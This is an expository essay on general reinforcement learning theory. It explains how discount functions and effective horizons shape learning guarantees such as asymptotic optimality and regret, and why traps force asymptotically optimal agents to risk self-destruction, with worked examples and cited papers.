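# Why far-sighted agents resist learning guarantees: traps, exploration and recoverability

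## How far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent, usually a computer program, starts out ignorant of its surroundings. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Theorists try to prove learning guarantees, which are theorems that an agent that began in ignorance will end up acting almost as well as one that knew its surroundings from the start. Such theorems exist for many kinds of agent, but they become harder to prove, and in some cases false, as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. A far-sighted agent has more to lose from a mistake it cannot undo, may need longer experiments to learn what it needs to know, and gives weight to consequences it has had no chance to observe.

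Most of the standard results concern Markov decision processes, environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and the latest action. They usually also assume that the agent can always return to the states that matter. The effects of far-sightedness show up most clearly in general reinforcement learning, which makes neither assumption. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) motivates such a theory by noting that the real world is not fully observable and that some losses, such as the loss of an arm, are permanent.

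### The agent and its single life

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, based on the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the history and the latest action. The number of possible actions and observations is finite, but the environment can depend on the history in any way, so it can respond at step 10,000 to something the agent did at step 3.

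In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The model strictly separates the agent from its environment, so they affect each other only through actions and observations. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the world it acts on.

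The agent can never restart, so whatever it does at step t can affect every later step. By contrast, a program that learns a video game typically plays thousands of games from the same starting position, so a disastrous move ruins only one game.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any rewards with an upper and lower limit can be rescaled to fit this range, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the best policy. Without such limits, as Leike points out, the sums below might be infinite and it would no longer be clear which action is best.

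### Weights on future rewards

An agent that lives forever cannot compare policies by their total reward, because a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 1 at every tenth step both have an infinite total. Averages also cause problems, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and taking it at step k gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent that knows it will live for m steps does best to wait until step m. As m goes to infinity, the limiting policy is to wait forever and earn nothing, even though the agent could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

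The usual remedy is a discount function, a list of weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on, none of them negative, whose sum is finite. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by γ_t. The weight that remains from step t onwards is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

The subscript is the step at which the reward arrives, so the reward at step 500 carries the weight γ_500 whether the agent considers it from step 1 or from step 499. Poorly chosen weights can make an agent overturn its own plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it plans to collect the larger reward at the next step, but when that step comes it waits again, so it never collects anything.

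An agent that attaches its weights to dates will do what it planned to do in any situation it reaches. Lattimore and Hutter proved this and also the converse. If a scheme never leads any agent in any environment to reverse its plans, it must use the same list of weights at every step, apart from a constant factor that may change between steps and has no effect on choices. If the weights depend only on the delay, the only consistent scheme is geometric discounting, in which each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. So an agent that is to become more far-sighted over time without contradicting its earlier plans has to attach its weights to dates.

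### Value, and why it has to be normalised

The value of a policy, in a given environment and after a given history, is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the weight that remains:

V_t = (1/Γ_t) × the expected value of (γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value does too. A policy that earns 0.7 at every future step has a value of 0.7 at every age. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same history in the same environment.

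Dividing by Γ_t does not change which policy is best, because at each step it divides every policy's score by the same number. Without the division, though, comparing values late in an agent's life would be worthless. If γ_t = 0.99^t, the remaining weight is 99 at step 1 and about 0.004 at step 1,000. By step 1,000, the undivided values of the best imaginable policy and a policy that earns nothing from then on therefore differ by at most about 0.004, and this gap keeps shrinking. Every agent would "learn to act optimally" by this measure, including one that learned nothing. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, the 2002 paper in which Hutter introduced the normalised value, also points out that without the division, future values go to zero for every policy in every environment. With the division, a gap of 0.1 means a loss of a tenth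 of the remaining weight, whether at step 1 or step 1,000,000.

### The effective horizon

How far ahead does such an agent look? Strictly speaking it looks ahead forever, if the weights never run out. The useful question is how many steps contain nearly all of the remaining weight. For a small fraction ε, the effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which

Γ_(t+k) / Γ_t ≤ ε.

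With ε = 0.05, the rewards that lie beyond the effective horizon make up at most 5 per cent of what the agent still cares about. Two policies that yield identical rewards up to that point can differ in value by at most 0.05, however differently they turn out later. (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan use the phrase in another sense: Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, mean by it a measure of how hard a decision process is, roughly the number of steps one must search ahead before random play from there on is enough to identify the best action.)

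Three discount functions show how differently the horizon can behave as the agent ages.

The first discount function is geometric, γ_t = 0.99^t. The ratio Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t is then 0.99^k, which does not depend on t. It is at most 0.05 once k reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, a little over 298, so the horizon is 299 steps at every age.

For the second, γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, one can replace the sum by an integral, which gives Γ_t ≈ 2e^(−√t), an approximation that gets better as t grows. The condition for the horizon becomes

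e^(−(√(t+k) − √t)) ≤ ε, or √(t+k) ≥ √t + ln(1/ε).

Squaring both sides and subtracting t leaves

k ≥ 2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)².

With ε = 0.05, this comes to about 610 steps at t = 10,000 and about 6,000 at t = 1,000,000. The horizon keeps growing, but it falls as a share of the agent's age, from 6 per cent at the earlier date to 0.6 per cent at the later one. Leike's printed formula for this discount function omits the factor 2 and so gives roughly half the true horizon, though the horizon still grows in proportion to √t.

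The third function is γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)). Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so all but the first term of the sum cancels, leaving Γ_t = 1/t. The condition t/(t+k) ≤ 0.05 first holds at k = 19t, so an agent of age t has to look ahead nineteen times its age to take in 95 per cent of the remaining weight. At every t, half of the remaining weight lies at time 2t or later.

| Horizon | γ_t | Γ_t | H_t(0.05) | At t = 10,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
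|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.99^t | 100 × 0.99^t | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Sublinear | e^(−√t)/√t | ≈ 2e^(−√t) | ≈ 6√t + 9 | ≈ 610 | ≈ 6,000 |
| Linear | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | 19t | 190,000 | 19,000,000 |

The names in the first column describe how the horizon grows over time, not how long it is. A geometric discount with γ = 0.999999 has an effective horizon of about three million steps, but it is still bounded because the horizon stays the same at every t. An agent with this discount looks much further ahead than the table's linear agent at t = 10,000, but less far at t = 1,000,000. Horizons can also grow faster than linearly. For example, one discount function that Hutter lists, approximately 1/(t ln² t), puts half of the remaining weight beyond about time t².

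### Why let the horizon grow?

Practitioners nearly always discount geometrically. This makes the mathematics easy and gives the weights a natural interpretation as a risk of death: an agent with γ = 0.99 values the future as if it had a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards. Under the same interpretation, the linear-horizon function describes an agent whose risk of death falls and whose expected remaining life grows as it ages. Since γ_(t+1)/γ_t = t/(t+2), the implied risk at step t is 2/(t+2), which is about 2 per cent at step 100 and 0.02 per cent at step 10,000.

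One of the two reasons Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* for admitting other discount functions is that people generally become less myopic as they grow older, and an artificial agent should be allowed to do the same. Hutter had already estimated roughly that a person aged k years seldom plans for more than perhaps the next k years. This fits the discount function 1/(t(t+1)), under which half of an agent's concern for the future falls within a period as long as its life so far. The estimate describes people only loosely, since few eighty-year-olds plan for another eighty years, and no theorem depends on it.

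A better argument, to my reader's eye or anyone's, starts from the wish to have the agent care about its whole future.

 

The formal condition is that Γ_t never reaches zero. This excludes an agent whose rewards stop counting after a fixed step, and admits all three functions in the table. A bounded horizon meets the condition but still limits how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, all rewards more than 299 steps away together get less than a twentieth of the total weight, whatever the agent's age, and the designer has to choose this horizon before knowing what the agent will face. For any fixed horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter gives the example that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but hopeless for chess. A horizon that grows with age eventually covers any task of finite length, and the designer doesn't have to choose a time-scale in advance.

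Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tried to demonstrate such an agent in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They gave the agent complete knowledge of its environment to isolate the effect of discounting. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or forgo that and collect 1,000 at the end of a six-step path. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always following the path earned 33,000. With the weights t^(−1.01), which give a horizon that grows linearly with time, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally kept to the long path, earning 15,412 in total. The experimenters detected no step at which it departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

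The theory predicts this consistency, but the discount function is less likely to explain the hundred short-sighted steps. At step 1 the weighted value of the large reward is 1,000 × 6^(−1.01), or about 164, while seven small rewards in a row are worth about 10, so an agent that planned exactly would have started down the long path at once. By Hutter's formula, half of the total weight falls on rewards more than 10^30 times the agent's age away, so the discount function is far-sighted. The program planned only approximately, by sampling possible futures up to seven steps deep, and that search probably caused the early short-sightedness.

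The other reason that Lattimore and Hutter give is mathematical: the rate at which the effective horizon grows decides which learning guarantees exist.

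## What a learning guarantee promises

A learning guarantee has to hold in every environment in a class, such as all those a computer could simulate, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. A guarantee for a single environment would be trivial, since some policy happens to do the right thing there from the first step.

Most of the guarantees use one quantity, the gap between the best the agent could do from now on and what it will in fact do. If μ is the true environment, π the agent's policy and h_t the history before step t, then

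g_t = V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t).

The first term is the optimal value and the second is the value of continuing with π. Both start from the history the agent itself has produced. The gap lies between 0 and 1 and is random because the environment and the policy may both involve chance.

### Three ways for the gap to vanish

Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap g_t goes to zero with probability 1. This means that for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a step after which the gap stays below ε.

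Under weak asymptotic optimality, only the running average has to go to zero:

(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)/n → 0 with probability 1.

Large errors may then recur forever, as long as the share of time the agent spends on them shrinks toward zero. Lattimore and Hutter, who introduced both definitions, concede that the weak one is somewhat arbitrary. A stricter version could require the number of large errors in n steps to grow more slowly than log n, rather than just more slowly than n. They chose the most lenient version that they thought still made sense.

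Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step t to go to zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove this for an agent that repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, the requirement is equivalent to another that is easier to picture: for every ε, the probability that the gap exceeds ε goes to zero. (The expected gap is at most ε plus that probability, and the probability is at most the expected gap divided by ε.)

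Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. If the gaps go to zero, so does their running average, and because the gaps are bounded, so does their expectation. Neither of the two weaker criteria implies the other. Weak optimality limits the share of time an agent spends on bad mistakes, while optimality in mean limits the probability of a bad mistake at any given late step.

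### Taking over from someone else

The three definitions above apply only to histories that the agent's own policy produces. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* uses a more demanding property called self-optimising. The past actions can be arbitrary, while the true environment supplies the observations and rewards. If the policy takes over at step t, its gap must go to zero with probability 1 as t grows.

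A chess program that always opens in the same way could become faultless in every position its own play leads to, which would make it strongly optimal in that environment, while still blundering in positions it never reaches. A self-optimising program would also have to play well from positions that another player's choices had produced. Self-optimisation implies strong optimality because it must hold whatever policy chose the past actions, including the agent's own. Considering every past avoids a practical problem, since a proof about the agent's own history requires knowing roughly what that history looks like, which is usually hard to work out.

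The definition also allows a different policy for each starting time t. The policies that take over at steps 1,000 and 1,001 may each begin with experiments. A single agent could not imitate all of these policies, because it would keep restarting its experiments and never finish them.

The same paper uses "self-optimising" in a second sense, which concerns the average reward over a whole life of m steps. Each m has its own policy, designed for that lifespan, and the average reward of these policies must approach the best possible average as m grows. This criterion is close to regret.

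### Regret compares whole lives

Regret is the expected reward that an agent forfeits, up to step m, by not following the best policy for μ from the start:

R_m(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[r_1 + … + r_m under π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m under π].

Regret is sublinear if R_m/m goes to zero as m grows. For example, a regret of √m averages 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.001 per step over a million.

The rival policy π′ starts at step 1 with full knowledge of the environment, so π's past actions don't affect the rewards it can get. They do affect the optimal value in the definition of the gap. Asymptotic optimality therefore compares ways of continuing from the agent's present situation, whereas regret compares everything from step 1 onward.

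Regret also ignores the discount function, so an agent can have large regret even when it knows its environment fully. For example, an environment might have one button that works once. The agent earns nothing until it presses the button, and if it does so at step k, it earns 1 at each of the next k steps and nothing after that. An agent that knows this and discounts with γ = 0.99 does best to press at step 69, for a total reward of 69. Its gap is then zero at every step. But pressing at step 5,000 would maximize the total over 10,000 steps, earning 5,000. The agent's regret over m steps is m/2 − 69 for every even m from 138 on, so it grows linearly with m. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret where the environment doesn't allow recovery.

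### Learnability as patience grows

Another definition keeps the comparison of whole lives but puts the discount back. Take geometric discounting and let the discount factor γ approach 1. For each γ there is a policy π_γ, and its loss is the gap at the very first step, before anything has happened:

L(γ) = V*_μ(start) − V^(π_γ)_μ(start).

A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies makes L(γ) go to zero, as γ approaches 1, for every environment μ in the class. This definition concerns a series of agents, each more patient than the last and each judged over its whole life, rather than one agent as it ages.

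If experiments do no lasting damage, a more patient agent loses a smaller share of its value to a fixed number of them. An agent that spends its first 100 steps experimenting and earns nothing during them loses at most 1 − γ^100 of its value, which is 0.63 for γ = 0.99, 0.095 for γ = 0.999 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999.

Leike and colleagues use "learnable" for classes in which some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret. That is the stronger condition. A discounted total is a weighted average of totals over finite lives,

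(1 − γ) × (r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …) = sum over m of (1 − γ)² γ^(m−1) × (r_1 + … + r_m),

so L(γ) can be no larger than the sum over m of (1 − γ)² γ^(m−1) R_m. If one replaces R_m by m, this sum equals exactly 1 for every γ. As γ approaches 1, the weights also move towards longer and longer lives, where a sublinear R_m is a tiny fraction of m. The sum then goes to zero, and the same policy serves for every γ.

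The converse fails, as the button environment shows. A class containing only that environment is trivially learnable, since each γ has its own best step at which to press. But no single policy has sublinear regret there. If a policy presses at some step, that step is far too early for a long enough life, and if it never presses, it earns nothing.

### Testing the guarantees on particular agents

Suppose a robot earns 0.8 at each of its first 500 steps and then, at step 501, drives into a pit it can never leave. It could have gone on earning 0.8 forever, but in the pit it earns 0 whatever it does. The best policy for a robot in the pit also earns 0, so from step 502 the gap is zero. In this environment the robot is therefore asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, which implies the other two, but its regret is 7,600 after 10,000 steps and 799,600 after a million.

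The gap reflects the mistake only before the robot makes it. Just before the fatal action the gap is 0.8, because the robot is about to lose everything it could still have earned. One step later the gap no longer includes this loss, because no policy can recover it. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they introduced the definitions, and thought it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments that do not let the agent return to where it was. They add that it also affects "probably approximately correct" algorithms, a family with explicit error bounds, when these run on arbitrary finite Markov decision processes. Regret does include the loss, but measuring it does not prevent it. If the agent cannot tell beforehand which action is ruinous, there may be no policy with sublinear regret.

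Leike and colleagues give an example in the opposite direction. A bandit is an environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, and each arm gives rewards with fixed probabilities, whatever has happened before. Theirs has two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. It makes 20 bad pulls in a million steps and 30 in a billion, so its regret grows only logarithmically.

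With geometric discounting, however, the current step always carries a share 1 − γ of the remaining weight. Each bad pull therefore creates a gap of at least 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99, whether it happens at step 8 or step 2^40. The gap never converges to zero, and neither does the expected gap, because the agent and the bandit are both deterministic. So the agent is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. It is still weakly optimal, because bad pulls become so rare that the gap averaged over time converges to zero.

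Whether an agent is strongly optimal depends on its horizon. Under the linear-horizon discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the current step carries 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight. The gap at the nth bad pull is then roughly 4/(3t), which goes to zero, so an agent with the same behaviour is strongly optimal in this bandit. An isolated mistake affects a shrinking share of a far-sighted agent's future, but a constant share for an agent with a bounded horizon.

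Optimality in mean without weak optimality needs some randomness. Suppose an agent facing the same two arms tosses a biased coin at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. At step 2^k, with probability 1/k, it commits to the bad arm until step 2^(k+1), and otherwise it pulls the good arm over that stretch. The probability that it is on the bad arm at a given late step goes to zero, so the expected gap does too, and the expected regret is sublinear. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the tosses are independent, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad stretches. By the end of each one, that stretch makes up about half of the agent's steps so far, which pushes the average gap back up to about a half or more.

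An agent can have low regret without being even weakly optimal. Suppose that in each pair of steps an agent can choose to receive a reward of 1 and then 0, or 0 and then 1. An agent that always chooses the later reward never falls more than 1 behind in total. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, its normalized discounted value is 1/3 below the optimum at the start of every pair and 1/6 below it in the middle.

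| Agent (geometric discounting) | Strong | Weak | In mean | Sublinear regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the pit | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Informed button-presser | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | yes | no | yes |
| Coin-tosser | no | no | yes | yes |
| Taker of late payments | no | no | no | yes |

Each row covers one environment, whereas a guarantee must hold for every environment in a class. The rows still show that neither asymptotic optimality nor sublinear regret implies the other. Leike and colleagues prove that optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, but only under further assumptions about the discount function and recovery from mistakes.

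### Why there is no date

None of the definitions specifies a step by which the agent must have learned. They all concern limits, which do not depend on any finite number of steps, so an agent that acts at random for its first million steps and only then starts to learn can still be strongly asymptotically optimal. As Leike and colleagues remark, this fits poorly with discounting. At step 1, the agent puts nearly all of its weight on rewards within its first effective horizon, and an asymptotic guarantee does not restrict how it acts during that period.

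Optimality in mean implies that for every ε and δ there is a step T after which the probability of a gap above ε stays below δ. But T depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know. A "probably approximately correct" theorem would give a formula for how long the agent needs, given ε, δ and a few known facts about the environment.

No such formula can exist for a broad enough class. Suppose the class contains one environment for every k, in which the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, while the right lever gives 0 before step k and 1 from then on. For any proposed step T, the class contains environments in which the right lever starts giving rewards only after T. These environments look the same up to step T, so no agent can know by then which one it is in. If the agent keeps pulling the left lever, its gap may be close to zero at step T and then jump to 1/2 at step k.

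Guarantees for narrower classes of environments can include a date. For bandits with K arms, no algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret below order √(Km), and known algorithms have explicit bounds close to this. For Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, the corresponding figure is √(DSAm), where D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. If the process contains a pit like the robot's, D is infinite and the bound no longer gives a date.

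Even when the rate of learning is known, it may be impossible to calculate when an agent will perform well. For Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps visiting every state, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives policies whose average loss per step over a life of m steps is at most c × m^(−1/3). Cutting that bound to a tenth takes a life a thousand times as long. But the constant c depends on the environment, and the agent cannot calculate it without knowing which environment it is in.

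## Traps and what the horizon puts at stake

A trap is a situation, such as the robot's pit, from which an agent can never regain the best value previously available to it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. By either definition, a trap can be mild. If an agent could have earned 0.8 per step forever and can now earn at most 0.7, it loses at least 0.1 at every later step, or at least 100,000 over a million steps.

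For Markov decision processes with finitely many states, Kosoy also gives a test for whether a single action enters a trap. The test takes the best value the agent can still reach after the action, in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If this limit is lower than the limit for some other action in the same state, the action has done permanent damage, because any fixed number of bad steps doesn't affect the limit. Suppose one action gives no reward for 1,000 steps and then a reward of 1 forever, while another immediately gives a reward of 0.99 forever. The limits are 1 and 0.99, so the second action enters a trap. An agent that knows both outcomes will still prefer the second action unless its γ is above about 0.99999.

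### The two doors

An agent chooses between two doors at its first step and never gets another choice. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever. In the other world, the doors are swapped. Hutter described this pair of worlds in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and called the two outcomes heaven and hell, names that later authors have kept.

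Let p be the probability that the agent takes the left door. Its expected regret over m steps is (1 − p)m in the world where the left door is good, and pm in the other world. These add up to m for every p, so at least one is m/2 or more. An agent that always takes the same door has regret m in one world. Tossing a fair coin reduces the worst case to m/2, and no policy can make it lower.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, point out that the agent may know the entire structure of the problem, including that the two worlds are equally likely. Its expected regret is still m/2, because it doesn't know which world it is in.

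Letting the agent wait doesn't help either. Suppose it can stay in the hall and receive a reward of 0.9 per step for as long as it likes. If it never opens a door, it loses 0.1 per step in both worlds, so its regret is m/10, which is smaller but still linear in m. Waiting would avoid regret only if the hall gave the same reward as heaven.

The argument has four premises, and every remedy for traps denies at least one of them.

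- Both worlds are possible. A designer who knows which door is bad can build that knowledge into the agent, or can give it a policy that is certain to be safe. Kosoy argues that nobody can overcome the problem without some prior knowledge of the environment. For any task that people can already do, the knowledge exists, and the difficulty lies in getting it into the algorithm.
- The first choice is final. If the agent can walk back out, or if somebody returns it to the start from time to time, a wrong door costs only a limited number of steps. Osband and Van Roy note that sublinear regret requires some condition of this kind. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the most common approach in the literature, and object that a vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.
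- Nothing reveals the answer beforehand. A sign on the door would settle the matter, and so would a mentor who knows the doors and whom the agent can ask.
- The standard of comparison is an agent that knew the answer from the start. Asymptotic optimality uses a different standard, by which an agent behind the bad door counts as optimal, like the robot in the pit. Plaut and colleagues criticise the criterion for treating an agent in hell as a success. One could also compare the agent with the policy that has the highest expected value under its own prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments at the start. If it thinks the two worlds equally likely, it does as well as it can by that standard whichever door it takes.

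### Temporary and permanent losses

In the two-door example, an agent's patience doesn't change the share of value it loses. The doors give reward from the first step, so an agent with γ = 0.1 loses as large a share as one with γ = 0.999. For every γ, the expected loss of normalised value is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, so the pair of worlds is not learnable even in the sense that allows γ to approach 1. The horizon matters when one compares traps with ordinary mistakes, or when the harm comes late.

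The same work by Hutter describes a hard problem that is not a trap. One of N possible outputs earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn 0. The agent can only try them one at a time, and for any order it chooses, there is an environment in which the right output comes last. With N = 101, it may earn nothing for 100 steps and then 1 at every step after that. The table compares this temporary loss with a permanent one. The current step has a weight of 1, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ).

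| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted total if nothing goes wrong | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lost if the first 100 steps earn nothing | 9.9997 | 95 |
| The same as a share of value | 99.997% | 9.5% |
| Lost if no step ever earns anything | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same as a share of value | 100% | 100% |

For the agent with γ = 0.9, losing 100 steps is almost as bad as losing everything forever, since the two losses differ by 0.003 per cent of its value. For the agent with γ = 0.999, the permanent loss is more than ten times as bad. Kosoy gives a general bound on temporary losses. In a finite Markov decision process, a mistake that enters no trap reduces the agent's value by at most about (1 − γ) times a quantity that depends on the environment and stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The share of value lost to any such mistake therefore goes to zero, while the share lost to a trap does not.

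Whether a far-sighted agent has more to lose from a trap depends on how the loss is measured. The permanent loss is the same share of normalised value for both agents, but in total discounted reward it is 10 for the short-sighted agent and 1,000 for the far-sighted one. Learning guarantees use the share, so by their measure a trap that takes effect immediately is equally bad at every horizon. The total matters when an agent weighs a trap against a one-off gain, because the gain adds the same amount of discounted reward for both agents.

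### A trap that closes after 100 steps

Suppose that an agent earns 1/2 at every step and has a button that works once. Pressing it raises the current reward from 1/2 to 1. The reward then goes back to 1/2 for the next 99 steps, and from the hundredth step after the press it is 0 forever. Pressing gains 1/2 now and costs

1/2 × (γ^100 + γ^101 + γ^102 + …) = γ^100 / (2(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.9 this loss is about 0.00013, so the agent presses the button at its first step even if it knows exactly what will happen. The disaster lies far beyond its effective horizon, which is 29 steps for ε = 0.05. For γ = 0.999 the loss is about 452, and an agent that knows what the button does will never press it. The gain and loss from pressing are equal at a γ of about 0.967.

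The agent with γ = 0.9 follows its optimal policy, so its gap is zero at every step. Its regret after m steps is m/2 − 50 for m ≥ 100, which comes to 4,950 after 10,000 steps. Leike and colleagues warned that an optimal discounted policy can have linear regret like this. They attribute it to short-sightedness, because the policy makes a choice that increases reward within its horizon but ruins the rewards beyond it. More learning would not prevent this, because the agent already knows everything about its environment. Leike describes the extreme case, an agent with a horizon of one step, as so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it".

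The agent with γ = 0.999 would refuse to press the button, but only if it knew what the button did. How much it loses by not knowing depends on what else the button might do. If the only other possibility is that the button is harmless, the agent should leave it alone, forgoing at most half a unit out of a discounted total of about 500. The dilemma becomes serious when the possible gain is as large as the possible loss.

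In a second world, the press also gives the extra half-unit, but after 100 steps the reward rises to 1 forever instead of falling to 0. The two worlds look the same before the agent presses and for 99 steps afterwards. For the agent with γ = 0.9, pressing at once is the best policy in both worlds, so it loses no reward by not knowing which one it is in.

The agent with γ = 0.999 loses about 0.452 of its normalised value if it presses at the first step in the bad world, and about 0.453 if it never presses in the good world. Pressing later, or with some probability, reduces the loss in one world but raises it in the other by almost the same amount. Whatever it does, the agent loses at least 0.226 in one of the two worlds. This minimum rises to 1/4 as γ approaches 1.

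Here a longer horizon does make a guarantee impossible. A short-sighted agent has a policy that is optimal in both worlds, but a far-sighted agent has no policy that is close to optimal in both. The short-sighted agent has such a policy only because it ignores nearly everything that happens after the hundredth step.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma behind the two doors. An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so both skipping it and trying it are risky. If we judge the agent by regret, both risks count, and no policy avoids both. Disaster doesn't count under asymptotic optimality, so only the reason to try the action remains.

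Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. He sums this up in a line he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, which means that the agent's value does not approach 1. Under these conditions, they prove that any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

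An event remains accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. More exactly, a kind of situation that a program could identify must recur infinitely often, and a fixed course of action lasting k steps from that situation must cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. If no such situation and course of action exist, the event has become inaccessible.

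The main step of the proof shows that the agent tries everything again and again. Suppose a red button is within reach infinitely often, but the agent presses it only seven times. Consider a second world that is identical to the true one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer can simulate this world too, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there. Since the agent never presses the button an eighth time, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.

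In the imagined world, the optimal value is 1 whenever the button is within reach, because the agent could press it and go to heaven. The agent's own value there stays below 1 by some margin, because its experience is the same as in the true world, which has no heaven. The gap between the two values therefore never goes to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent must press the button an eighth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and Cohen and colleagues extend it from single actions to courses of action of any finite length.

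If the agent's destruction stays accessible, the agent takes the dangerous course infinitely often, with a chance of at least ε of being destroyed each time. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the share of the agent's time during which the event could happen shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent might therefore survive dangers that keep recurring but become rarer and rarer.

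### What the theorem excludes

The "No Heaven" assumption is easy to meet. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, for example at every other step under geometric discounting. A designer can satisfy the assumption by capping rewards at 0.99, since the value then never exceeds 0.99. The assumption excludes a world in which somebody has decided to give the agent near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that recognised this could stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues regard as freezing its policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents they review, including the one that Leike and colleagues analysed, keep trying everything even where such a heaven is accessible.

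The term "destruction" is deliberately left undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes. The theorem holds for any such event, and for pleasant or trivial events as well.

They call an agent "incapacitated" when destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities too. They compare this to mental hospitals, where the staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself and so has lost nothing. The theorem may therefore be harmless for an agent with few powers, but it is alarming for one that can act widely in a world where dangerous opportunities keep coming up.

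The theorem does not bound when the attempts occur, and they may be so far apart that the agent outlives any period its designers care about. It also makes no assumption about the discount function, so a short horizon offers no protection. In the proof, a reward of 1 that starts immediately draws the agent to the button, and this matters as much to an agent with γ = 0.9 as to one with γ = 0.999. This danger comes from the guarantee itself, unlike the delayed trap, which is dangerous only at some horizons.

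### Whether asymptotic optimality is worth having

Asymptotic optimality may therefore be a poor goal, and Cohen and colleagues lean toward this view. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal by never finding out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. They instead propose a more modest guarantee for an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor.

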